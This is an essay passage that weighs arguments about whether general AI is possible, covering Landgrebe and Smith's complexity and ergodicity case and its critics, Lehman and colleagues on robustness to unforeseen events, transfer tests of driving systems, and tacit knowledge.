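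An earlier version of the argument was about conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that general AI would have to imitate human dialogue, and that no program can do so because dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. They reasoned that each remark changes the context for the next, and that speakers keep changing what they are trying to do. Language models have since learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject, so the claim that no program can imitate dialogue looks much weaker than it did in 2019. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith treat language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right, and maintain that human cognitive behaviour as a whole still cannot be modelled.

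### What makes a system complex

A system can be complicated without being complex in the sense used here. A jet engine has thousands of parts, but its design is fixed and engineers can predict how it will behave. Landgrebe and Smith call such predictable systems logic systems. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) summarises the book's seven criteria for a complex system. A stock market meets most of them.

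| Mark | Meaning | In a stock market |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Elements come and go, and new kinds appear | Companies list and go bankrupt, and somebody invents the index fund |
| Element-dependent interactions | Elements have different roles, which can change | A central bank and a pension fund affect prices differently |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once | No exact match, though interest rates, taxes and fear all act on prices together |
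| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over possible states does not predict the system's path | The average of all possible histories may look nothing like the one that investors live through |
| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down | New money and news keep arriving |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving | An online forum starts to move share prices |
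| Chaos | Small differences at the start can grow into large ones | One mistaken order sets off a wave of selling |

Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, separates two arguments that use these marks. The argument from coping is that people get by in an environment full of markets, storms and other people, which nobody can model adequately, whereas a computer could get by only by modelling them. The argument from emulation is that the brain is itself a complex system and so cannot be imitated in software. The book's numbered steps set out the argument from emulation, while the 2026 essay puts more weight on the environment.

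### Ergodicity and a losing bet

Landgrebe and Smith call the lack of ergodicity the formal core of their case. A quantity X is ergodic if its average over a long time, in a single history, equals its average over all possible histories:

(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T) / T → E[X] as T grows

The score on a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will a thousand people who roll it once each.

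Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic quantity from Peters's *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019). In each round, a player tosses a coin that multiplies her wealth by 1.5 for heads and by 0.6 for tails. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail, in either order, has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, a loss of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

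Suppose many people start with $100 each. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents. About 14 per cent of players are ahead, since it takes at least 56 heads to make a profit. A few big winners hold nearly all the money.

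Peters, a physicist, thinks economists have made serious mistakes by ignoring this difference. The Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) describes a paper by economists who reject his wider claims. Their disagreement does not affect the arithmetic of the bet.

### Does "non-ergodic" mean "impossible to learn"?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodic processes create a gap between empirical and true risk in machine learning. If a process is non-ergodic, they write, the data a system encounters in use will be distributed differently from its training data, so good training results do not guarantee good performance in use.

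But in Peters's game the distribution is the same in every round, so a learner can discover it from the data. If she divides the wealth after each round by the wealth before it, she will see both multipliers within a few tosses. After 1,000 tosses she can estimate the chance of heads to within about 3 percentage points. A player needs heads about 56 per cent of the time to break even in the long run, so she can be confident that the bet ruins people. Peters points out that the growth rate is ergodic in this game even though wealth is not, and the data are easy to learn from once the learner looks at growth instead of wealth.

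Other non-ergodic processes are learnable too. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one of which lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and an observer watches one drawn at random and tossed for ever. The average across all possible histories is 50 per cent heads, but each history settles at either 90 or 10 per cent. After 20 tosses the observer can almost certainly tell which coin it is. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) makes the general point that a learner facing a mixture of ergodic processes needs to predict only the one she is "stuck" in. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) proves a related result for stationary processes, whose statistical pattern does not change over time. An observer can learn, in a weak technical sense, a division of such a process into components that is sufficient for prediction.

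Non-ergodicity does cause trouble for a system that trains on one history and then works in another. For example, records of the first coin will mislead anyone who bets on the second. But the problem is that the learner has the wrong data, and recording tosses of the second coin would solve it.

Chaos is a separate property, and a process can be both chaotic and ergodic. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part, and repeats. An error of one millionth in the starting number doubles at every step, so the prediction is useless after 20 steps. But for nearly every starting number, the sequence spends half its time below one half in the long run. A learner can work out the rule, predict a few steps ahead and get the long-run averages right.

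A distribution can change without chaos or non-ergodicity, as when a casino replaces a fair die with a loaded one. Landgrebe and Smith tend not to distinguish these properties. Their other everyday example of ergodicity is a bottle of water at rest, which they say becomes non-ergodic when somebody heats or shakes it. Heating or shaking the water changes its conditions, whereas Peters's game is non-ergodic even though its conditions never change.

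They anticipate part of this objection. In the 2026 essay they say that the bet "does not generalise to real complex systems" because it is too regular. This is reasonable for a market, where the multipliers change and new kinds of event sometimes appear. *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the book's description of such data as coming from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution". But with this reply they give up the bet as evidence, and the real obstacle becomes novelty and change, with ergodicity contributing little.

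The argument also moves from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A system with no guarantee of doing well in a changed world may still do well there. How often that happens depends on what the old and new situations have in common, and cannot be worked out from a definition of ergodicity.

### Do people cope?

Simon thinks the argument from coping uses "cope" in two senses. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of the storm or the market, then people do not cope. Most investors fail to beat the market, and nobody knows whether it will rain on a given street a month from now, so people pack both sun lotion and an umbrella. If getting by in this way counts as coping, then rough rules and imperfect models are enough, and a computer can have those. Simon adds that computer models, though flawed, may be the best tools for coping with hurricanes.

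Simon also doubts that good approximations are as scarce as the book implies. No general formula gives the exact paths of three or more bodies under mutual gravity, but NASA has hit an asteroid about 160 metres across, 7 million miles away, hard enough to change its course. He concedes that a market is harder because its elements keep changing, unlike the asteroid's.

I expect Landgrebe and Smith would answer that people can cope, if imperfectly, with situations they have never met before, and that machines lack this ability.

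They write that the brain can respond adequately to such events "without any preparation", which they call intelligence. The second edition adds practical intelligence, the skill people use without being aware of it, such as a croupier's feel for the wheel, and they believe nobody could ever collect training data for it. These are serious claims, but they compare what people and machines do when something new happens, so mathematics cannot settle them without experiments.

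### Copying a brain and building another intelligence

The argument from emulation has a similar weakness, which Simon (2024) develops in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but meteorologists can simulate an imaginary hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a program that makes every choice a particular woman would make, but still possible to build one with human-level intelligence. The first kind of program matters to people who hope to upload their minds, but general AI requires only the second.

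Simon compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which made music even though they could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. Just as a sceptic would have to show that drumming needs those variations to be music, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that intelligence depends on the features of the brain that software cannot copy.

The 2026 essay argues that intelligence seems to require the whole system, because intoxication and brain disease damage thinking. But this shows only that a human brain needs its parts. A bird with damaged feathers flies badly, though aircraft fly without any. Rapaport (2023) makes the same point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* by quoting the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

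A defender could still claim that an intelligent machine must at least be complex in the book's sense. Simon replies that some computer systems may already be. For example, a neural network's parameters evolve during training, and small differences can lead to quite different results. He also observes that complexity alone does not make a system intelligent, since hurricanes are complex too.

Without A2, the argument from emulation cannot rule out general AI. The remaining question is whether a machine that is not a copy of a brain could handle a changing world, which is the subject of the argument from coping.

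### Impossible, or only very hard?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what is impossible under the laws of physics and what is mathematically impossible. They place general AI in the last group, alongside solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program existed, somebody could write a second program that uses it to predict the second program's own behaviour, then runs for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stops if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no program can make it correctly in every case.

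Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, objects that the book contains no such proof. He says the authors show only that people know of no way to model complex systems adequately, and then conclude that there cannot be one. The authors anticipate this objection and argue that success would take a discovery greater than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled it out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. The book's comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because well-established laws of physics forbid a perpetual motion machine, while nobody has established a law that forbids general AI.

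The book makes one short deductive argument. A computer is a logic system, so anything that runs on it is a process in a logic system and cannot be a process of the complex system it describes. Simon thinks this confuses a model with its subject. A weather program runs on a predictable machine but still models the weather.

Rapaport's other complaint, that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection, is less convincing, given their definition of "adequate". He makes a stronger objection when he asks why a machine should have to predict conversations to take part in them.

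Saba's (2022) review, which shares the title of the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds much of the argument compelling but has two reservations. He says that somebody may discover the missing mathematics, and that engineers can build things they cannot model, such as a program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method can predict what all such programs will do, yet they run on ordinary computers.

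Saba's example shows that B1 is ambiguous. "A mathematical model" may mean a theory that lets engineers predict a system's behaviour before they build it. In that case B1 is false, because OpenAI built GPT-3 without designing or predicting its ability to pick up tasks from a few examples. The phrase may instead mean any program that produces the behaviour, including a trained network with billions of parameters that no one understands. B1 is then true by definition, but B2 becomes the claim that no such program could ever exist or be found. Failures to write equations for the brain are weak evidence for that claim.

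### Can a network represent any function?

Some defenders of neural networks answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. It concerns networks of this form:

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

A, b and C hold the adjustable numbers, and σ is a simple function, such as a smooth step, that the network applies to each number. If σ is not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of f everywhere in the region. For example, a big enough network could match a chart of one day's temperatures to within a tenth of a degree. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the argument goes, some network can produce it.

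Landgrebe and Smith accept the universal approximation theorem but name three limits. The theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the right network. It covers only bounded regions, while the world is open and changing. It also assumes a fixed function to approximate, which a complex system may not have.

Because of the limit on training, the theorem does not prove that general AI is possible. A network that fits today's temperatures perfectly may still predict tomorrow's badly. The other two limits matter less. A camera's pixels stay within the same range of brightness whatever it photographs, so even a traffic signal that nobody has seen before produces an input inside the bounded region. The function can also take in everything the system has experienced, so the same picture can lead to a different action after the system has learned a new rule. Over a finite life this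 is a single function, even if the world keeps changing. The theorem therefore removes the worry that networks are too simple to represent intelligent behaviour, but leaves open whether anybody can train one to have it.

### Can a computer simulate the brain?

Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith starts from physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised simple computer, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He argued that this would require a quantum computer. Since the brain is a finite physical system, the principle implies that a computer could in theory simulate it.

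Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical. They first respond, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation needs the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all that. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but evolution produced brains without measuring anything, and engineers who want a different intelligent system have no starting state to copy.

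Their last response is that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path and could not forecast an open world, but brains can't forecast it either. A simulated person who received the same sights and sounds as a real one would cope just as well, and by the book's definition coping that well is general intelligence.

In this reply the authors also say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known, which is an important concession. They describe the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. The halting problem is a different sort of obstacle, since no amount of knowledge would produce a program that solves it. The authors still say that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence, but their reason is now much closer to Rapaport's reading, in which the task is extremely hard and nobody has proved it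 impossible.

### A prediction about new sequences

Landgrebe and Smith make one prediction that others can check. They expect tests built from constantly renewed data to show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Taken literally, the prediction is false, because current models can add two ten-digit numbers even though hardly any of the possible sums can appear in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences that differ from the training data in some deeper way, such as new kinds of task. They would need to say how different a task must be. Otherwise, a defender of the prediction could always describe a model's success as a variation on something in the training data, and a critic could blame any failure on an unfair test.

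Landgrebe and Smith's own essay makes their prediction harder to test. The test calls for evaluations that resist optimisation, but they are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects reliable performance in a changing world without developers learning to optimise for it. If they are right about that, no result could count against their prediction. Tasks written after a model has finished training are an imperfect but usable substitute. Repeated success on tasks of a really new kind would be strong evidence that Landgrebe and Smith are wrong, though failures would not prove that general AI is impossible, as they acknowledge.

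## The case that machine learning leaves out unforeseeable events

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that any machine could ever cope with a changing world. Lehman and colleagues, who gave the example of the trailer full of traffic lights, agree that today's systems often cope badly, but write that they "are not skeptics of algorithmic intelligence". They are AI researchers who criticize the mathematics of their own field because it describes a world in which nothing unforeseeable happens. Researchers who start from that mathematics rarely work directly on how machines could handle unforeseeable events, and many expect bigger models and more data to solve the problem along the way.

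Lehman and colleagues call an agent robust if it succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations that nobody could have foreseen. One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which ships carried from Europe to the Great Lakes in their ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The mussels spread quickly, crowding out native species and clogging water pipes, although their ancestors had never lived in an American lake.

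### What reinforcement learning assumes

The paper concentrates on reinforcement learning, the branch of the field most concerned with acting. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the probabilities behind all this never change. Training looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of the following sum as large as possible:

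G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The model usually assumes that the agent will work in the environment it trained in. Engineers know this is false, so they vary the training environment, for example by changing the lighting or the friction of the road. This helps with the changes they thought of. The mathematics doesn't help them choose which changes to include, so all the foresight has to come from the engineers.

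Discounting reduces the effect of distant rewards and penalties on the agent's decisions. With γ at 0.99, a reward or penalty 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its value. A disaster at that distance with a penalty of a million points counts for only 43, so the agent will accept it in return for 50 points now. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes. Engineers can increase γ to 0.999, which raises the weight to 0.37, but training usually becomes slower and less stable. Other algorithms drop the discount and maximise the average reward. Their theory often assumes ergodicity, which here implies that the agent can recover from any mistake, but a car can't recover from driving off a cliff.

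Training also divides experience into separate episodes. If a walking robot can reach its goal slightly faster by straining its motors, it earns the reward for speed in that episode. The harm from worn motors comes in later episodes, and training never links it to the earlier straining. After training, the robot runs continuously and the wear adds up.

Expected reward does not reflect some risks, even within an episode. Suppose one taxi takes 40 minutes, give or take 5, and another takes 40 minutes, give or take 20. An agent that loses a point for every minute will rate them equally, although a traveller with a train to catch in 50 minutes would prefer the first. A designer can fix this by rewarding the agent for catching the train, but only if she foresees that the traveller may have one to catch.

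The last assumption concerns the number of agents. Training measures how often one agent fails, but a company may put hundreds of copies on the road. Suppose each of 500 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, the company loses about one car every two days. If they are caused by a rare kind of weather that the cars' shared policy can't handle, the average is the same, but the company may see no trouble for years and then lose all 500 in an afternoon. Something like this has happened to the American robotaxi company Waymo. According to *Londra sokaklarında sürücüsüz dönem*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, its cars stopped in traffic during a large power cut in San Francisco, trapping passengers, and the company suspended the service for a time.

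### The mushroom

A neural network always gives an answer, however strange the input. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds an undescribed species whose measurements fall among those of mushrooms it knows. The agent's network will classify the new mushroom like others with similar measurements, but the researchers say a sensible agent would leave it alone, even if it looks like a mixture of edible kinds.

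Suppose, for illustration, that a meal is worth 1 point, death loses 1,000, and the network estimates a 99.95 per cent chance that the mushroom is edible. The expected value of eating it is 0.9995 − 0.5, or about half a point, so the agent eats. But the network's estimate is based on species in its training data. If only 90 per cent of undiscovered species that look like this one are edible, the expected value is 0.9 − 100, or about −99, and eating it is a mistake.

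The agent's arithmetic is correct, but it applies a probability for familiar species to unfamiliar ones. Training never corrected this because all the mushrooms in training were familiar.

However, a person who refuses the mushroom is generalising too. She knows that people have died from eating mushrooms they could not identify, and she treats this one as another such case. Books are full of such warnings, so a model trained on a large archive could learn the same rule. The example shows that judging by a few shared features can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that data can't teach caution. Lehman and colleagues partly accept this, noting that language models have probably been trained on Knight's work and may have learned something from it about how to act under uncertainty.

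### Noticing novelty and learning to learn

An engineer might add an alarm that goes off when an input is unlike the training data. Researchers in open-world recognition build classifiers of this kind, which can flag objects outside their known categories. This is nearly enough for the mushroom, since the agent can always walk away. It is not enough for a car on a motorway that detects something strange blowing towards it, because the car still has to decide what to do. Braking hard for a plastic bag may cause a crash, and so may failing to brake for a mattress.

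Another proposal is meta-learning, or training a system on many tasks so that it learns how to learn. Lehman and colleagues think the usual version has the same limitation, because somebody still has to choose the training tasks, just as somebody chooses the pictures for a classifier. Suppose developers train a robot in ten thousand different kitchens. Its best policy in training is to identify the kind of kitchen it is in and carry out a routine it has already perfected. The robot can get full marks without having to work out how to use an appliance that none of the kitchens contained.

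But this describes a robot with room to store a routine for every sort of kitchen. Branwen argued that with enough variety, a general method may become easier to learn than a long list of special ones. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention that language models learn from examples in their prompts, and that this may be a kind of meta-learning nobody designed. Their objection shows that training on many tasks does not require a general ability to learn. Only experiments can show whether training produces one anyway, because that depends on the tasks and the network.

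### Two ways of meeting the unknown

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach **anticipate and train**. Developers collect as many situations as they can, add others they think might arise, train one policy on all of them and release it. When it fails somewhere, they add that case and train again. The alternative is **diversify and filter**, in which many different agents face the future as it arrives, and those that cannot handle it disappear. The authors see this in science, where experiments eliminate theories, and in markets, where customers eliminate firms. Their main example is evolution, and they credit its success to four features:

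- **Persistence is the test.** A lineage survives only if it keeps coping with whatever happens, and there is no date after which the test ends.
- **Life keeps diversifying.** Each species amounts to a different bet on how to make a living, and new bets replace those that fail.
- **Organisms surprise one another.** When one species changes, it creates new conditions for others, so the unforeseen events keep coming.
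- **Everything can change.** Evolution can alter bodies, brains and even the way an animal learns.

Evolution tests lineages over very long periods. Trilobites, for example, flourished for more than 200 million years and then declined as better-adapted predators, such as early fish with jaws, appeared. By contrast, if a self-driving car makes ten decisions a second and is trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, it takes almost no account of anything more than two minutes ahead.

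Some of the surviving strategies are very simple. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and they can apply this rule to an animal that no toad has ever met. Mice are afraid of open spaces. Some pine cones stay closed until a fire has cleared away competing plants.

The comparison makes evolution look better than it is, though, because we see mainly the species that succeeded. People noticed the zebra mussel because it thrived, and nobody keeps a full list of animals that crossed an ocean in a ship's tank and died on arrival. Most species that have ever lived are extinct. Life as a whole is robust because it can continue even when nearly all species die out. A carmaker can't put a thousand different driving policies on the road and keep the ones that crash least. It could do this in simulation, but then someone has to write the unexpected events into the simulation.

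Lehman and colleagues suggest two ways to prepare models for unforeseen events. Developers could train a varied population of policies on ordinary situations, then discard those that fail on rare cases written by people or language models. They could also train language models on text in the order people wrote it, keep the models that cope best with each new period, and train varied versions of those on the next. The second idea is attractive because the surprises come from history, so no one has to invent them.

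### Whether evolution learned from data

Evolution can count as an example of learning from data, although it looks like an alternative to it in this argument. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the standard theory of evolution and current machine learning as similar processes of statistical optimisation. Success is measured by average fitness in evolution and by average accuracy or reward in machine learning. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) draws the same parallel, but warns against matching populations, organisms and genes one by one with the parts of a machine learning system.

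If evolution learned from data, it learned from generated data. Each organism was an attempt at living, and the feedback was whether it left descendants. No one wrote in any knowledge by hand, yet the process produced human intelligence. This is good evidence that trial and error can do so, given enough trials, and against the claim that generated data could never be enough. Lehman and colleagues accept this conclusion and call evolution "the algorithm that takes the bitter lesson to its logical conclusion".

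Evolution gives much less support to the claim that an archive is enough, since its only archive was the genes of the survivors. It also gives no useful estimate of the time or resources needed, because its trials took billions of years and used the whole surface of the Earth.

Evolution also improved its own methods of learning, whereas in reinforcement learning people normally make such improvements. Deep Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, turned out to overestimate the value of its options, and researchers wrote a corrected version. An agent using the original could not have repaired this fault itself, because its learning algorithm was fixed. This fits Patel's view that evolution gave people a good way of learning rather than a store of knowledge.

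### No guarantee is not the same as failure

Much of the paper's argument, like Landgrebe and Smith's, shows only that nothing guarantees success in a changing world. Lehman and colleagues are mostly careful not to claim more. They say there is no theoretical reason to expect models to behave sensibly far from their training data, and that scaling "seemingly" does not solve the problem, but they accept that the failures of current models keep changing.

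They also make a stronger claim, that optimising for a closed world can make an agent worse in an open one. Suppose an airline trains a system to choose how much fuel each plane carries, using only records of normal flights. Extra fuel is heavy, so the system learns to carry just enough to arrive. It scores better than a cautious planner until an airport closes without warning and a plane lacks the fuel to divert. The authors say something similar happened before the financial crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models that assumed mortgage defaults could not become highly correlated. The problem is real, and more training on the same flights would make it worse. But training on records that include airport closures would help, so the argument doesn't show what happens when a model trains on nearly everything people have written.

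Language models are the obvious challenge to the paper, because hundreds of millions of people bring them unplanned requests. Lehman and colleagues answer that the training data is extremely broad and that large networks generalise surprisingly well, so much language use amounts to "a form of interpolation in a highly-abstracted space", or filling in between known points. No one may ever have asked for a poem about Belgian tax law, but a model trained on both poems and tax law can combine them. On this account, most requests that look new are close to the model's training data, and ordinary use rarely requires robustness to the unforeseen.

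They expect the weakness to show up in tasks with few similar examples in the training data, such as ARC puzzles and jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get a model to break its rules. They think written reasoning helps, but that a model may still reason badly about an unforeseen kind of problem. They also suspect a weakness in training from human feedback, in which a second model learns what people prefer and scores the first model's answers. The second model may give a correct but very original answer a low score because it looks strange. They propose testing this with problems that have unusual correct solutions.

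Like Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about new sequences, the interpolation account can fit almost any result unless someone specifies how new a task is before the model tries it. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no convincing definition of what makes one situation qualitatively different from another.

### Attempts to formalise and test the problem

The authors suspect that unknown unknowns may be beyond mathematics, and invite others to prove them wrong. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) is one attempt. Its agent starts without knowing all the states its environment can be in. When it reaches a state it did not know existed, it adds the state to its list with a neutral starting value and continues learning. The method has a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy, that is competitive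 with the limits for agents that know every state from the beginning.

So mathematics can describe an agent whose list of possibilities grows. But the guarantee is about total reward over many episodes, where early mistakes become a small share. This works for a maze with an undiscovered room, but not when an early mistake is fatal, such as eating a poisonous mushroom, because the agent has no later episodes.

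*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a cautious rule instead. In one experiment, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process picks new probabilities at every step, so past results don't reliably predict future ones. The agent plays the second machine because its worst case, 0.4, is better than the first machine's, 0.3. It keeps doing so even if the first machine has paid out more often, since a hostile process could be luring it there. This is a precise form of Knightian uncertainty, but it isn't an unknown unknown, because the experimenter told the agent both ranges in advance.

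A more open-ended test would change the rules of a game. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024), which Lehman and colleagues cite, proposes that an agent learn chess and then find, partway through a game, that rooks move like bishops. In the hardest version, an agent trained on chess variants has to play backgammon or poker after seeing only five or ten demonstration games. Language models' training data includes the rules of backgammon, so a fair version for them would need newly invented games.

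None of these directly compares diversify and filter with anticipate and train, which is the comparison the paper most needs.

### Driving in an unfamiliar country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues wrote that moving a driving system trained only in the US to the UK, with no further training, seemed "exceedingly ambitious". People who learned to drive in the US regularly drive in the UK without further training, though uncomfortably.

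Wayve, a London company, soon reported results in the opposite direction. In March 2025, UKTN's *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* reported that the company's system performed as well in the US as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the system did poorly at first in the US and improved fivefold with 100 hours of local data. After 400 more hours, Wayve reported a 40-fold improvement. If that figure is measured from the starting point, the system was about 40 times worse before its American training, on whatever measure the company used. This supports the paper's doubt about untrained transfer, but it also shows that 500 hours of local data were enough to close the gap.

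Wayve's system drove three times better on its first test in Germany than on its first test in the US. By then it had trained on both British and American roads, and Germans, like Americans, drive on the right.

Wayve then took a single model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it, according to Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). It had no earlier data from 14 per cent of them, about 13 cities. The total later passed 500 cities, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*. The results are impressive, but Wayve's fleets had collected training data in London, California, Germany and Japan, so that data already included traffic on both sides of the road. People also supervised all the driving on the 90-city tour.

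Waymo comes closest to the paper's example, because it is taking an American system to London. Waymo (2026) describes its preparations, which included tests on a closed course, tens of thousands of miles driven by local professionals, and training in a simulated London. In April 2026 the software began driving in the city with specialists behind the wheel. Wayve is based in London, and its public service with Uber also began with safety drivers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* puts the authorised fleet at 15 cars in September 2026.

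In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) more directly tested moving a driving policy to a city it was not trained on. They trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston, where people drive on the right, and put it in a simulated Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42 per cent of trials. They then gave it a map of Singapore, with speed limits and traffic density, and let copies of the policy practise driving among one another. A copy gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for crashing or leaving the road. Success rose to over 90 per cent, without any recordings of Singapore drivers.

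*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar drop for a system that plans directly from its sensors. After training on Boston data alone, its path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Its collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. When the system was allowed to adjust itself as it drove, it recovered 8 to 46 per cent of the lost safety, depending on the district.

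A third result points the other way. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies entirely by practice in simulation, without imitating human drivers. One policy practised only on maps of American cities. Each policy's score on maps from elsewhere, including Singapore, hardly depended on where it had trained, and the policies drove on the left without being told to. A policy that had learned to follow lanes could do this because the map data includes the direction of each lane. Wang and colleagues' policy, which had learned to copy Boston drivers, did much worse in Singapore until it had practised. Both results favour generated data over recordings, although the two teams measured success differently.

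Yet driving on the left in Britain is a poor example of an unknown unknown, because engineers and visiting American drivers already know about it. The transfer tests measure how well a system handles a change that people can describe in advance, and engineers can prepare for such a change with local data, a map or practice.

Wu and colleagues' results show that training on anticipated rare hazards can improve a driving policy. They filled their simulator with roadworks, crashed cars and pedestrians crossing in the wrong place, varied at random. Their policy then scored 70.87 out of 100 on a test made up of similar scenes, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system. They attribute the gain to practice, since the test scenes resemble ones it had already met. But their simulator represents every vehicle as a box with a size, a position and a speed, so a trailer full of traffic lights would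 look like any other trailer.

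## The case that a system must act in the world to learn enough

Wang and colleagues' driving policy learned by copying Boston drivers, and it did badly in Singapore until it practised there. Several leading researchers think that general intelligence likewise cannot come from human records alone, but that a machine could learn the rest by trying things and seeing what happens. They argue that much of what people know was never written down, that records seldom show what causes what, and that records do not go beyond what humans know.

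### Skills nobody can describe

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but cannot explain how they do it. AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s. As Transformer recounts, they asked doctors how to spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, but the program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that adding rules would never supply the missing knowledge, because human skill depends on having a body and on a feel for the situation that no list of facts can capture.

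Polanyi's own example of a skill people cannot describe was recognising faces, which networks now learn from photographs without being told how. Such a skill may still show in its results, and a network can learn it from those. By the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that his objection to rules does not apply to networks, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without similar bodies and needs. Where examples are scarce, companies can pay experts to produce them, as AI laboratories already do.

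Some skills also depend on the learner's own body. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, a former student of Sutton's, says that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a very different sound. A recording gives him the sound to aim for, but he has to find the movements himself. Each robot's motors have their own friction and wear, so a robot cannot learn everything it needs from films of other robots.

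A robot therefore needs some data of its own, but perhaps not much. Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot control data, according to *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). Robot data made up less than 0.01 per cent of the training hours. Robots using the model completed 65 to 80 per cent of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. These were simple tasks in controlled laboratories, and a harder skill might need a larger share of robot data.

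### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described another kind of unrecorded knowledge, that of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper can make a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half-empty, but the ships have left by the time a statistician has counted them. Hayek was arguing against central planning, but an archive goes out of date just as a planner's statistics do. Sutton similarly says he cares what the investors he is talking to are thinking, and he can't learn that from any dataset.

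A system does not need this knowledge in its training data if it can find the information when needed. A language model can read this morning's sailing list, or write to the harbour office and ask. Amodei puts a lot of weight on this ability to learn from a prompt. Sutton thinks it is not enough, because reading does not change the model's parameters.

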